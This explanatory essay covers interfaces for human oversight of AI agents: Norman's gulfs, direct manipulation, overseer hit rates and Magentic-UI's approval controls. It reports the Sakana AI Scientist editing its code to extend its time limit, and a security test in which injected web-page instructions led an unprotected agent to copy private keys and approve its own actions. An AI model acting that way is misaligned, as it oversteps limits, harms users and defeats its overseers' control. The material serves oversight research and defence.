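# Interfaces for human oversight of AI agent actions and the gulf of execution

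## What an AI agent does and what its overseer needs to see

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a booking system. It is built on a language model, which is software that produces text by predicting what comes next. A computer-use agent works through the screens of websites and applications, clicking, scrolling and typing where a person would. Agents misread requests and make mistakes, so an overseer has to notice and correct their unwanted actions. The overseer is often the person who made the request, and sometimes a colleague assigned to watch the agent.

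An oversight interface consists of what the overseer can see of the agent's work and the controls for changing it. Many of the concepts for analysing such interfaces date from the 1980s, when researchers in human-computer interaction were trying to explain why computers were so hard to use. One concept, the gulf of execution, is the distance between what a person intends and the operations a system requires to achieve it. An agent performs those operations itself, but the person may still struggle to tell what happened, a difficulty the same researchers called the gulf of evaluation.

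### From request to result

In an invented example, a traveller lives in a city with two stations, Central and Riverside, and wants to spend Friday in Northport with a friend. She types to an agent: "Buy the cheapest two train tickets to Northport on Friday."

If she had booked the tickets herself, she would have opened the rail company's website and filled in a form. She has to enter a departure station, so she picks Central, ten minutes' walk from home. She enters the date and two passengers, sorts by price and reads down the list. The first fare is £27 each with no refund. Two lines below is a £34 fare that she can cancel until the night before, and she chooses it because her friend has a cold. Booking this way takes ten tedious minutes, but she has to choose the station, and she sees the fare type and refund terms before she pays.

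The agent interprets "cheapest" as the lowest price from any station in the city. It searches both stations, finds a £19 non-refundable fare from Riverside at 05:50, fills in the names, pays, and reports that it has booked two tickets to Northport on Friday for £38. The report is true, but the booking is wrong for this traveller. The request didn't specify the station, the fare type, the refund terms or whether both seats had to be on the same train, so the agent had to choose. Its mistake is a silent error, meaning one that produces no warning, failed test or visible fault.

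*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni et al., 2025) describes the underlying change from traditional programs to modern AI. In a traditional program, the user picks an operation, the program performs it, and the user assesses the output. With modern AI, the user describes a desired outcome, the AI interprets that description and decides which operations to perform, and the user assesses the result. The paper acknowledges that this idea has precedents. A programmer who queries a database in SQL also describes the data wanted and leaves the retrieval steps to the machine. But SQL has a strict grammar, while English requests leave details out. The paper's example is "Write me a TODO app", which doesn't specify the programming language, platform or features.

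For an agent with tools, the middle of that cycle is a loop. The agent interprets the request, forms a plan, takes an action, and receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returns, such as a new page, a file, or an error message. It uses the observation to choose its next action, and sometimes to make a new plan, and repeats this until it delivers a result. If the £19 fare sells out while the agent is typing names, the agent will do something that wasn't in any earlier version of its plan.

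A person can step in at several points in this loop. Before the run, the person can review and edit the agent's plan (co-planning). During the run, the agent may stop and ask for approval before a particular action (action confirmation), or the person may pause it and operate the software directly (takeover). Afterwards, the person can inspect the result and the trace, which is the record the interface displays of the agent's plan, actions, stated reasons and screenshots.

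Each point has a weakness, as the ticket example shows. A plan reading "search fares, choose the cheapest, pay" looks harmless because nobody knows before the search that the cheapest fare leaves from Riverside. A confirmation box reading "Pay £38?" appears at the right moment but may omit the station. The receipt includes everything, but it arrives after the agent has bought a non-refundable fare. Checking afterwards can also be slow. Terry and colleagues recall that twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem in geometry, and could not certify it.

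*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, or what the overseer knows, and intervention, or what the overseer can change. The division is useful because an interface can support one without the other. A stop button is little help to a traveller who cannot see which station the agent has chosen, and even a perfect trace comes too late to stop the payment if it appears only afterwards. Relevant cues also have to be accessible and timely, and the overseer has to notice them, which poor attention, motivation or training can prevent.

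### Norman's stages and the two gulfs

The standard account of how people operate machines comes from Norman's *Cognitive Engineering* (1986). It starts from a mismatch between people's goals, which they think of in their own terms, and a machine's physical controls and states. Someone running a bath cares about the water's temperature and total flow, but the two taps control the amounts of hot and cold water. The bather has to work out how to turn the taps to get the temperature and flow they want, then judge from the water coming out of the spout whether they have succeeded.

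Norman broke the activity into seven stages. The table sets them against the ticket example.

| Norman's stage | Booking by hand | Booking through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A Friday in Northport with a friend | The same |
| Intention | Buy two cheap tickets from a nearby station | Have the agent buy the cheapest two tickets |
| Action sequence | Work out which boxes to fill in | The traveller words a request; the agent plans the rest |
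| Execution | Type, click, pay | The traveller types one sentence; the agent types, clicks and pays |
| Perception | See each page as it loads | See whatever part of the trace the interface displays |
| Interpretation | Read "Riverside 05:50" as an early train from the far station | The same reading, if those words appear at all |
| Evaluation | Compare the fare with what both friends need | Compare the agent's report with needs she never stated |

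The gulf of execution runs from goals to the physical system, and a person crosses it by forming an intention, specifying actions and carrying them out. The gulf of evaluation runs the other way, from what the system displays to what the person needs to know to judge whether the outcome meets the goal. The person crosses it by perceiving, interpreting and comparing. *The Psychology of Everyday Actions*, a chapter in the 2013 edition of Norman's best-known book, describes this gulf as the effort needed to interpret the state of a device and decide whether it met expectations. Designers can narrow either gulf with better controls and displays, and users can narrow it by learning.

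Norman did not believe that the stages were cleanly separable, and he warned that people skip, repeat and reorder them. As one exception, he noted that a person monitoring a complex, ongoing operation often starts without a goal. An indicator drifts or an alarm sounds, and the operator diagnoses the fault before forming an intention. An overseer watching an agent is in much the same position, except that some agent errors trigger no alarm.

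Norman raised two more difficulties. The first is that when results arrive long after an action, the user may have forgotten the details of what she intended. His refrigerator needed 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, which made its two controls nearly impossible to learn. The second is that a user has intentions at several levels. In his example, a writer wants a letter to look better, decides to use block paragraphs, and so replaces one formatting code with another throughout the file. Each intention needs its own check, because the letter can still look ugly after the codes are replaced correctly. The ticket purchase also needs checking at several levels. The payment went through and the tickets are for Friday, but the traveller's friend has a cold and will not make a trip at 05:50. A trace can document the payment and the date thoroughly without helping the traveller see that the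 trip won't work for her friend.

Norman also saw a risk in handing too much over to a tool. A tool with too little intelligence leaves the user with much of the work of turning intention into action, but an intelligent tool that doesn't show what it is doing can leave the user merely watching. He wrote this decades before language models, and theorists have since revised the gulfs to fit them.

### Semantic and articulatory distance

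A display can be hard to understand in two different ways, which *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) distinguishes by treating every interface as a language. Turning a steering wheel and a number on a dial are both expressions in such a language. Each expression has a meaning and a physical form.

Semantic distance is the gap between what the user has in mind and what the interface's expressions mean. On the input side, it depends on whether the user can say what she wants in the interface's language, and whether she can say it concisely. On the output side, it is the amount of work she must do to tell from the display's meaning whether she has achieved her goal. For example, suppose an operator wants to control how fast the water level in a tank rises, but the meter shows only the current level. The operator has to watch the meter over time and subtract the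 readings mentally. Displaying the rate would remove that work.

Articulatory distance is the gap between the meaning of an expression and its form. Moving a mouse to move a cursor involves little articulatory distance because the gesture resembles the result. A table of numbers and a moving graph may show the same information about a changing quantity, but the graph has less articulatory distance because its shape follows the change.

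In Norman's terms, forming an intention spans the semantic distance of execution, and specifying the action spans its articulatory distance. When the user reads the system's output, interpreting it spans articulatory distance and evaluating it spans semantic distance. A trace of the ticket booking can fail at either step. If it reads "RVS 0550 ADV NR", it contains all the facts, but the codes are hard to understand, so the problem is articulatory. If it reads "clicked the third result, clicked Continue, clicked Pay", every word is plain English, but the traveller still has to work out which station the third result left from. That is a semantic problem, which neater formatting would not fix.

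Hutchins and colleagues cautioned that an expert can use an awkward program so fluently that it feels direct. The distance is unchanged, but the user has learned to cross it, and her skill is mistaken for a quality of the interface. The same caution ought to apply when an overseer who has read hundreds of traces says that one is easy to read.

### Direct manipulation

Shneiderman coined the term direct manipulation for interfaces in which people control visible objects with quick, reversible operations whose effects show at once. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation* (1983), set out the principles, usually given as three:

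1. The object of interest stays continuously in view.
2. The user acts physically, by pointing, dragging or pressing labelled buttons, instead of composing commands in a complex syntax.
3. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object is visible immediately.

The 1983 article has a fourth principle, that newcomers should be able to start with a few commands and learn the rest in layers. *Instrumental Interaction* (2024) notes that Shneiderman's later books dropped it, and that neither he nor other key publications defined "object of interest". The missing definition matters once an agent is involved, because the traveller's object of interest could be the ticket, the search page or the day out. An interface that keeps the agent's browser window in view continuously shows her an object, but it may not be the one she cares about.

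Shneiderman's favourite example was driving. The driver turns the wheel, sees the road swing, and corrects, which is much easier than issuing one command to turn left 30 degrees and another to find out where the car is. He also sketched a booking system similar to the invented one here. The user would choose a flight by pointing to cities on a map, then to a calendar, a clock and a seating plan with the taken seats crossed out. Someone booking that way would almost certainly notice the departure point.

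An agent that takes a typed request and returns a finished booking lacks most of the features of direct manipulation. The traveller sees no map, acts through a sentence, and cannot reverse a non-refundable purchase. Hutchins and colleagues would class this as a conversation about a hidden world, rather than a model world in which the user acts on the objects themselves. *Direct manipulation*, by Johnson and Roberts, is part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early commercial computer with a graphical screen. It observes that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a system as a tool, whereas natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or agent.

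Agents still have a place alongside direct-manipulation interfaces such as maps and seating plans. Hutchins and colleagues conceded that direct manipulation handles repetition, abstraction and whole classes of objects poorly, and that a script is better for doing the same thing many times. A traveller who wants the cheapest of 400 fares has good reason to let an agent compare them, but she loses the incidental checking that came with doing it herself.

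### Counting the errors that people catch

To find out whether an interface restores that checking, researchers need to measure oversight accuracy, which is how well an overseer separates wrong actions or results from right ones. This requires both the hit rate, which is the share of wrong actions or results that the overseer identifies as wrong, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct ones that the overseer rejects.

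In another invented example, the agent makes 100 bookings, 10 of which are wrong, and three overseers each review all 100.

| Overseer | Wrong bookings rejected (of 10) | Right bookings rejected (of 90) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Checks station and refund terms | 8 | 18 | 80% | 20% | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10 |

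Measured by percentage correct, an overseer who approves everything can score higher than one who checks. If *p* is the share of bookings that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the proportion of correct decisions is *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*). When *p* is one in ten, the right bookings count nine times as heavily as the wrong ones. The overseer who checks, with *H* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.2, scores 80% whatever the error rate. Blanket approval scores 1 − *p*, which rises as the agent improves and exceeds 80% whenever the agent errs in fewer than 20% of cases.

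The hit rate alone is no better, since a checker can get a perfect one by rejecting everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point and so holds the false-alarm rate fixed in its mathematical model of error checking. The chance of missing an error is then Φ(*a* − *b*√*I*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, *a* is a threshold set by the permitted false-alarm rate, *b* is the size of the error and *I* is the precision of the available evidence. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, *a* is about 1.64, and the checker misses roughly 74% of errors if *b*√*I* equals 1 and about 9% if it equals 3. With the false-alarm rate fixed, catching more errors of a given size requires better evidence, which in the ticket case could be as simple as printing the station next to the price.

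Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology these rates come from, uses them to calculate sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well someone tells wrong from right. It equals *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion, *c*, measures how ready they are to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), whose overseers are language models, discusses a hit rate of 99% alongside a false-alarm rate of 58%. Without the study's correction for extreme rates, that gives a *d′* of about 2.1, higher than the 1.7 of the careful overseer in the table, even though this overseer rejects more than half of the good work. The study also counts separately the hits in which the overseer names the actual fault. This is sensible because an overseer can reject faulty work for the wrong reason, as a traveller would by rejecting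 the Riverside booking because £38 looks expensive.

Studies define "hit rate" differently, so the definition needs to be checked in each one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts a hit when a person accepts correct advice and a false alarm when a person accepts incorrect advice, and it includes only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Overreliance, the acceptance of wrong output as right, appears there as a high false-alarm rate, but it appears as a low hit rate when a hit is defined as a caught error.

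Many studies measure speed, confidence, trust or satisfaction instead of counting the errors people catch. Speed is how long a task or decision takes, confidence is how sure people are of a judgement, trust is how willing they are to depend on the agent, and satisfaction is how much they liked using it. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) added direct manipulation to a chatbot for editing text, code and images, and found that participants were 50% faster and 25% more successful at their tasks, with prompts 72% shorter. These are gains in getting work done, and task success is closer to accuracy than speed is, but none of these figures measures how many of the system's wrong edits people noticed.

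The older theory also emphasises how an interface feels to its users. Shneiderman began from users' enthusiasm, Hutchins and colleagues set out to explain a feeling of directness, and Norman wanted systems that were pleasant, even fun. An overseer may need a somewhat less pleasant interface. The traveller could approve the £38 booking in four seconds, feel certain about it and give the agent five stars, yet have a hit rate of zero on that booking.

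## Theories of how delegation changes the two gulfs

Norman wrote about people who perform the operations themselves. When an agent does the clicking and typing, theorists disagree about what remains difficult for the user, and designers would need a different interface for each answer. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that a language model narrows the gulf of execution, because the user no longer has to specify and carry out actions, only form an intention. But they think forming that intention takes more work than it sounds, and they expect evaluation to get harder because the model's output is unpredictable. Other theorists place the remaining difficulty elsewhere.

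### Specification, process and validation

Terry and colleagues replace Norman's two gulfs with three. The specification gulf is the difficulty of getting an AI to understand the outcome a person wants, and of learning what the AI can do. The process gulf is the difficulty of understanding and steering how the AI produces that outcome. The validation gulf is the difficulty of verifying and understanding the result. The specification and process gulfs together make up Norman's gulf of execution, but the process gulf also overlaps with his gulf of evaluation, because knowing how the AI produced a result helps a person judge it.

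The split is useful because an AI can understand a request but carry it out badly, or carry out the wrong request very well. An image generator may produce a flawless photograph that omits half of what the user asked for. In the ticket example, the agent misinterpreted "cheapest" but made no errors in booking the fare.

Terry and colleagues discuss one remedy, a surrogate process, which is a simplified stand-in for what the machine did. Their example is a spreadsheet tool that writes code, translates it into plain-language steps, and lets the user edit those steps to produce new code. Study participants found the steps useful for understanding the code and for debugging. A surrogate's usefulness depends on how closely it matches the real process. The tool's steps follow from its code because it translates by fixed rules, but an agent's free-form summary of its own work is not guaranteed to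 match what the agent did.

Terry and colleagues want the user to confirm the AI's interpretation before it takes a costly, unsafe or irreversible action. Buying a non-refundable ticket is clearly such an action. They don't want people and machines to agree on everything in advance, because when a mistake would do little harm, letting the AI act and then correcting the result can be faster than refining the request.

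They are also more pessimistic than Norman, who thought good design could bridge his gulfs. They suspect that none of the three gulfs can be fully bridged for sufficiently advanced AI, because a very general system may be unable to convey everything it can do, even experts cannot interpret the workings of a neural network, and some results may exceed the user's expertise. They may be right, but many oversight failures have mundane causes, such as a missing station name.

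### The gulf of envisioning

Subramonyam and colleagues start with how people form an intention, a stage they think researchers have mostly taken for granted. Someone who clicks "Bold" has already decided to make a word bold, but someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may not have decided how long the toast should be, whether it should be funny, or whether to mention golf.

They define the gulf of envisioning as the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates how the model can produce a good result. It has three parts:

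- The capability gap is not knowing how to set up the task so that the model can do it.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request, when small changes in wording can change the output a lot.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the output, because the person skipped the work of planning it.

The intentionality gap bears most directly on oversight. Someone who writes a toast herself makes dozens of small decisions and develops standards for judging it along the way, whereas someone who asks a model for one starts by evaluating a finished text with few standards of her own. Subramonyam and colleagues expect people in this position to over-rely on the model. They distinguish this gap from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which comes from unclear feedback. A better display can narrow Norman's gulf, but it cannot supply standards that the user never formed.

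The traveller's case fits this account. When she booked by hand, she thought of a refundable ticket only when she came across one, so when she delegated the booking, it never occurred to her to want one. Even if the agent's report had listed the refund terms, she might have overlooked them.

The argument draws on cognitive psychology and examples from writing, but includes no count of errors. It also draws on a study of artists drawing still lifes, in which those who spent more effort rearranging and handling the objects made more original drawings. This suggests exploring a problem helps people form good criteria, but the study concerned making things, and checking another's work may be different. The idea has still gained support, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats the gulf of envisioning as a central design challenge, to be reduced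 by interfaces that support users and models that understand them better.

### The goal-plan-execution gap

Both accounts so far focus on a person and a model exchanging requests and outputs. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) examine what happens between the request and the output when the model has tools. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. Errors can enter when the agent turns the goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions.

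They also distinguish delegating action from delegating discretion. A driver delegates an action to an airbag, which does one thing under conditions that engineers fixed in advance. A user who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow. Their example is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When experiments exceeded its developers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. The instruction was clear enough, but an overseer would have had to see the procedure, because someone who read only the final results could have missed the breach.

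Norman's two gulfs both lie between the person and the machine, but much of the goal-plan-execution gap lies on the machine's side, where the overseer can see it only through the trace. Reading the trace can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

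### Does natural language close the gulf of execution?

Hutchins and colleagues' distinction between articulatory and semantic distance helps show how much of the gulf natural language removes. Typing an English sentence involves very little articulatory distance, since the user needs no menus, codes or syntax, but semantic distance can remain large. To specify her booking fully, the traveller would have to write something like "Leave from Central unless Riverside saves us more than £20 each, nothing before eight, seats on the same train, and pay up to £10 extra for a ticket we can cancel." That takes more thought than filling in the form. She also has to think of cancellation before seeing any fares that would remind her of it.

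Language does close the gulf for some requests. "Cancel my three o'clock meeting" expresses a complete intention if there is only one such meeting. Language also works when the choices left open don't matter to the user, or when the agent makes the choices she would have made. It fails when she has preferences she hasn't stated, especially ones she would have discovered only by doing the task.

The opposing claim, that the difficulty has moved into specification and checking, is closer to the truth but leaves out execution errors. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use three commercial or open-source agents on five tasks. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the action on the screen. In one case the activity list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9th. The user had specified the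 date correctly, but the agent failed to cross the ordinary gulf of execution between the intended date and the correct click, which left the user to check for the error.

### Shneiderman, Maes and mixed initiative

Researchers debated delegation to software long before language models. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences, and they published excerpts (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman defended direct manipulation because he wanted interfaces that people could understand, predict and control. He worried that autonomous software would make it unclear who was responsible for the outcome. For searching large collections, he preferred visual displays that users could filter quickly by hand.

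Maes argued that direct manipulation alone no longer suited the computing environment. People faced more information, which changed constantly, and many of them had no training. They couldn't attend to everything, so they needed software that tracked their interests and could act while they did something else. She saw agents as a complement to direct manipulation and thought users should be able to control how much an agent did. In her earlier agents for mail and meetings, the user set two confidence thresholds. The agent acted by itself above the higher threshold and only made a suggestion between the two.

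Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed a way to combine agents with direct manipulation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. His LookOut system inferred from an email whether the reader wanted to schedule a meeting, then chose between doing nothing, asking and acting. As Terry and colleagues note, he recommended that the software start a dialogue with users when their intentions were uncertain, and he wanted users to be able to start and stop its work.

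The underlying rule is to maximise expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *B* the benefit of acting when she does, and *L* the loss from acting when she doesn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds *L* / (*L* + *B*). If a correct booking saves the traveller £5 worth of time and a wrong one costs her £38, the agent should act alone only if it is more than 88% sure she wants the booking. If she could cancel a wrong booking for £2, the threshold would drop to 29%.

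Asking is often better than either. If a question takes attention she values at £1, asking is the best choice whenever the agent's confidence is between 20% and about 97%. This calculation makes the large assumption that she answers correctly. If a traveller approves "Pay £38?" without knowing the station, the question has used her attention without any benefit.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, extends the problem to one person supervising hundreds of agents that run continuously. The supervisor can no longer command each agent, so the main question becomes where to direct their attention. Each agent needs an escalation policy, a rule for when to stop and ask, that weighs the disruption of interrupting the supervisor against the risk of continuing.

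### Why watching is harder than doing

Psychologists who studied factories and cockpits had already found reasons to doubt that a person can simply supervise. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic statement of these doubts, argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators with the rest, including the cases too awkward to automate. Designers install automation because it outperforms operators, then ask operators to check that it is working. Operators get less practice at the task, so their skills fade while only the hard cases are left to them. Bainbridge also drew on vigilance research suggesting that people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens.

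A person who watches an agent instead of acting loses some of what Mica Endsley calls situation awareness. She distinguished three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The traveller might perceive "Riverside 05:50", comprehend that it means an early start across town, and project that her ill friend won't come. An interface that supports only perception leaves her to do the comprehension and projection, which are most of the work.

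Endsley also described the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people monitoring automation are slow to take over when it fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task to different degrees and then had the automated aid fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control over decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss mainly to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

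Overseeing an AI agent differs from operating a plant in several ways. A plant operator has to keep up with a running process, whereas someone reviewing a finished document can reread the agent's trace. Many agent tasks also end within minutes, too soon for the decline in attention that occurs over half an hour. But an agent's user often lacks the operator's training and alarms, and silent errors give her nothing to react to. Passi and Singh argue, much as Bainbridge did, that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its user becomes complacent.

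### The arithmetic of checking

A simple calculation quantifies these arguments. Suppose a run has *n* steps, each with probability *e* of being wrong, and an overseer checks every step with hit rate *H*. Each step then has probability *e*(1 − *H*) of containing an error she misses, so the probability that she misses at least one error in the run is 1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *H*))ⁿ. The table gives this probability for runs of 20 steps.

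| Error chance per step | Overseer's hit rate | Runs in which an error survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No checking | 33% |
| 2% | 90% | 4% |
| 2% | 50% | 18% |
| 2% | Falls steadily from 90% to 50% during the run | 11% |
| 0.2% | No checking | 4% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 2% |

The fourth row crudely models fatigue. The overseer performs as well as the 90% checker at the start of the run, but errors survive almost three times as often.

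The last two rows qualify the claim about reliable agents. If the error rate falls tenfold and the overseer stops checking altogether, about as many errors survive as when she caught 90% of the worse agent's errors. Complacency can cancel the gain from a better agent, but on these numbers it doesn't make matters worse. It would if the remaining errors were the more serious ones, or if people gave the better agent riskier work, and both seem quite likely.

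The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that each is visible at the step where it occurs, that the overseer's misses are also independent, and that every error she catches is repaired perfectly. Its least realistic assumption is that false alarms do no harm. In 100 runs the agent takes 2,000 steps, of which about 40 are wrong. An overseer with a 90% hit rate catches 36 of them. If her false-alarm rate is 20%, she also rejects 392 correct steps, or about eleven for every error caught, which few people would keep up for long.

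Correlation between errors can make the result better or worse. If one misreading spoils every later step, errors are concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case, 2% of runs are wrong from start to finish and the rest are perfect. Only 2% of runs then contain an error, instead of 33%, but each bad run is much worse. The overseer of such a run has 20 chances to notice that something is wrong.

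Correlated misses are more dangerous than independent ones. If two checkers each catch 90% of errors and miss independently, adding the second would cut the share of runs with a surviving error from 4% to 0.4%. But if both read the same trace, and the trace omits the departure station, the second checker will miss the same errors as the first, and the share will stay at 4%.

Checking more often doesn't necessarily catch more errors. A single check at the end that spots 90% of faulty runs leaves an error in 3.3% of all runs, slightly fewer than checking every step and catching 90% of the errors. Frequent checks are worth the extra effort only if they make each judgement easier, catch mistakes before they spread, or come before an irreversible action.

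### Where to place the confirmations

Zhou and colleagues treated the timing of checks as an optimisation problem. They based its structure on the behaviour of their eight participants, who tended to confirm whether the result looked right, diagnose an error by reviewing the steps from the beginning, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while the agent redid the remaining steps. Seven participants disliked checking only at the end. Checking everything also had little appeal, and one participant said they would rather do the task alone.

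Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. In slightly condensed notation, the expected time to finish the task is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) · [*d*(*m*) + *f*(*m*) + *r*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and the terms are as follows:

- *c* is the time the person needs to confirm the state after step *j*.
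- *P* is the probability that every step since the last check is correct, found by multiplying the steps' success rates.
- *Q*(*m*) is the probability that step *m* contains the first error, so that the steps between *i* and *m* succeed and *m* fails.
- *d*(*m*) is the time to inspect the steps up to *m* and find the error, *f*(*m*) the time to explain the fix, and *r*(*m*) the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*.
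- *V*(*x*) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step *x*, given the best choice of next check.

A program solves this by working backwards from the final step, which the person always checks. In the paper's example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every operation takes one unit of time. Once the person has verified step one, the best schedule checks after steps two, three and five, so steps four and five run without a check between them.

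Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each person did every kind of task both with scheduled checks and with a single check at the end. Six of the seven trials contained a planted error. Scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

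These results concern time and preference. Zhou and colleagues report no hit rates or false-alarm rates, and their model assumes that a person who checks a state always judges it correctly. Their first study casts doubt on that assumption, because participants failed to identify an error in 5 of its 40 trials. Two of those trials involved a hotel booking, where people couldn't easily say what counted as wrong. The model excludes such tasks by assuming a clear line between correct and incorrect output. It also assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake by itself.

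The other limitation is that the model accounts only for time. In a simulated 16-step task, it places a check after nearly every step when the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, when the agent gets 99% right. A single check at the end seems sensible for a shopping cart, but for the traveller it would come after the payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest also accounting for money and risk, and raise the possibility of mandatory checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

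### Predictions that experiments can test

These theories make different predictions about which errors people will catch, and most can be tested by planting errors in an agent's work and counting hits and false alarms.

1. If language removes articulatory distance but leaves semantic distance, typed requests should do well when people know exactly what they want and can easily put it into words. Pointing and dragging should do better when the target is hard to describe.
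2. If the intentionality gap is real, people who work out their own requirements before seeing a result should catch more errors than people who go straight to the result, even with identical traces. Equal hit rates at equal false-alarm rates would count against Subramonyam and colleagues.
3. Co-planning should help people catch misread goals. It should do little about errors that arise during execution, such as a wrong date behind a correct log entry, or about facts that nobody knows until the agent has searched.
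4. A longer trace should help only if it adds the fact that reveals the error. If volume alone raises hit rates, the worry about overloaded overseers is exaggerated.
5. On Bainbridge's and Endsley's accounts, hit rates should fall as errors become rarer and sessions longer, and people who do part of the task should notice more than people who only watch. An experiment with an error in almost every trial will tend to flatter the overseer.
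6. Intermediate confirmations should save time mainly when errors come early. Whether they also raise the hit rate is an open question, and frequent requests might lower it by teaching people to click "approve".

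## What current agent products show their users and let them control

Companies already offer agents that let people edit plans, watch the work, approve risky actions or take over. These products differ mainly in what makes the agent stop and ask the user. One of the most fully documented designs is Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released as open-source software. The paper *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025) explains the prototype's controls and reports several tests of them.

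### One booking in Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues describe an employee who wants to book a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work. If her request isn't clear enough to act on, the Orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, asks her a question. It then shows her a plan in plain English, with a title, details and an assigned agent for each step. She can rewrite a step, ask for changes in a message, have the plan regenerated, or accept it. Here she corrects the booking link and settles the pick-up spot. The system has at most searched the web by this point, so she has nothing to undo.

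While the agent works, the user sees a written account of its actions, with screenshots, next to the agent's own browser, where animations preview what it is about to do. When the agent finishes a step, the interface folds that step's actions under a banner that the user can reopen, and a progress bar moves forward.

Accepting the plan binds the agent only loosely. One step can cover many actions, and an agent that hits an error can change its approach within a step without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more than the step described, so a user who approves the plan and stops watching can't be sure the agent will keep to it.

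If the employee dislikes the seat the agent has picked, she can interrupt, choose another in the same browser, and tell the agent what she changed. The agent can also hand control to her, for instance when a website requires proof that its visitor is human. Mozannar and colleagues instructed the Orchestrator to do its best with the other agents before asking the user for help. They chose this wording through informal testing because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

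Before the payment, she encounters the action guard, which determines which actions need her approval. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks before taking an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with one that never is, such as scrolling. A click may be irreversible, so a language model assesses each click to determine whether it needs her approval. She can approve or reject any action the agent asks about. She can also make the agent ask before every action, and it asks separately before visiting any website outside a list she has allowed.

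Meanwhile she can start a second task, such as a summary of new research papers. A side panel lists her sessions, with a red dot beside any that require her attention. When the booking is finished, the agent gives a final answer, which she can check by reopening the steps or asking follow-up questions. If it booked the wrong shuttle, fixing the mistake now depends on the shuttle company.

### Microsoft's own tests

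Mozannar and colleagues first ran Magentic-UI without a user, on models from spring 2025. It completed 82% of tasks on WebVoyager, a test that uses live websites, but 43% on GAIA, a set of research questions on which people score 92%. On WebVoyager, the median failed run took 237 seconds and the median successful run took 114, so an unusually long run is a reason to check the result more carefully.

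They then added a simulated user, a second language model that commented on plans and answered the agents' questions. The agents alone completed 30.3% of 162 GAIA tasks. A simulated user running on a stronger model raised this to 42.6%. One running on the same model as the agents, but with extra information including a human-written plan for each task, raised the rate to 51.9%, although Magentic-UI asked this simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks.

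Magentic-UI's 21.6-point improvement is large, but it isn't clear how much of it came from oversight. The system relied on the better-informed user for the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for a good part of the gain. Also, few real users have a worked-out plan for the task they delegate.

In a security test, Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on an agent, including fake browser updates and web pages containing instructions aimed at language models. None worked against the default setup. With the protections switched off, text on a web page could get the agent to copy private keys, or to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. The default setup combined approval requests with a sealed-off computing environment and a browser that held none of the user's passwords, so we can't tell from this test how much the approval requests contributed.

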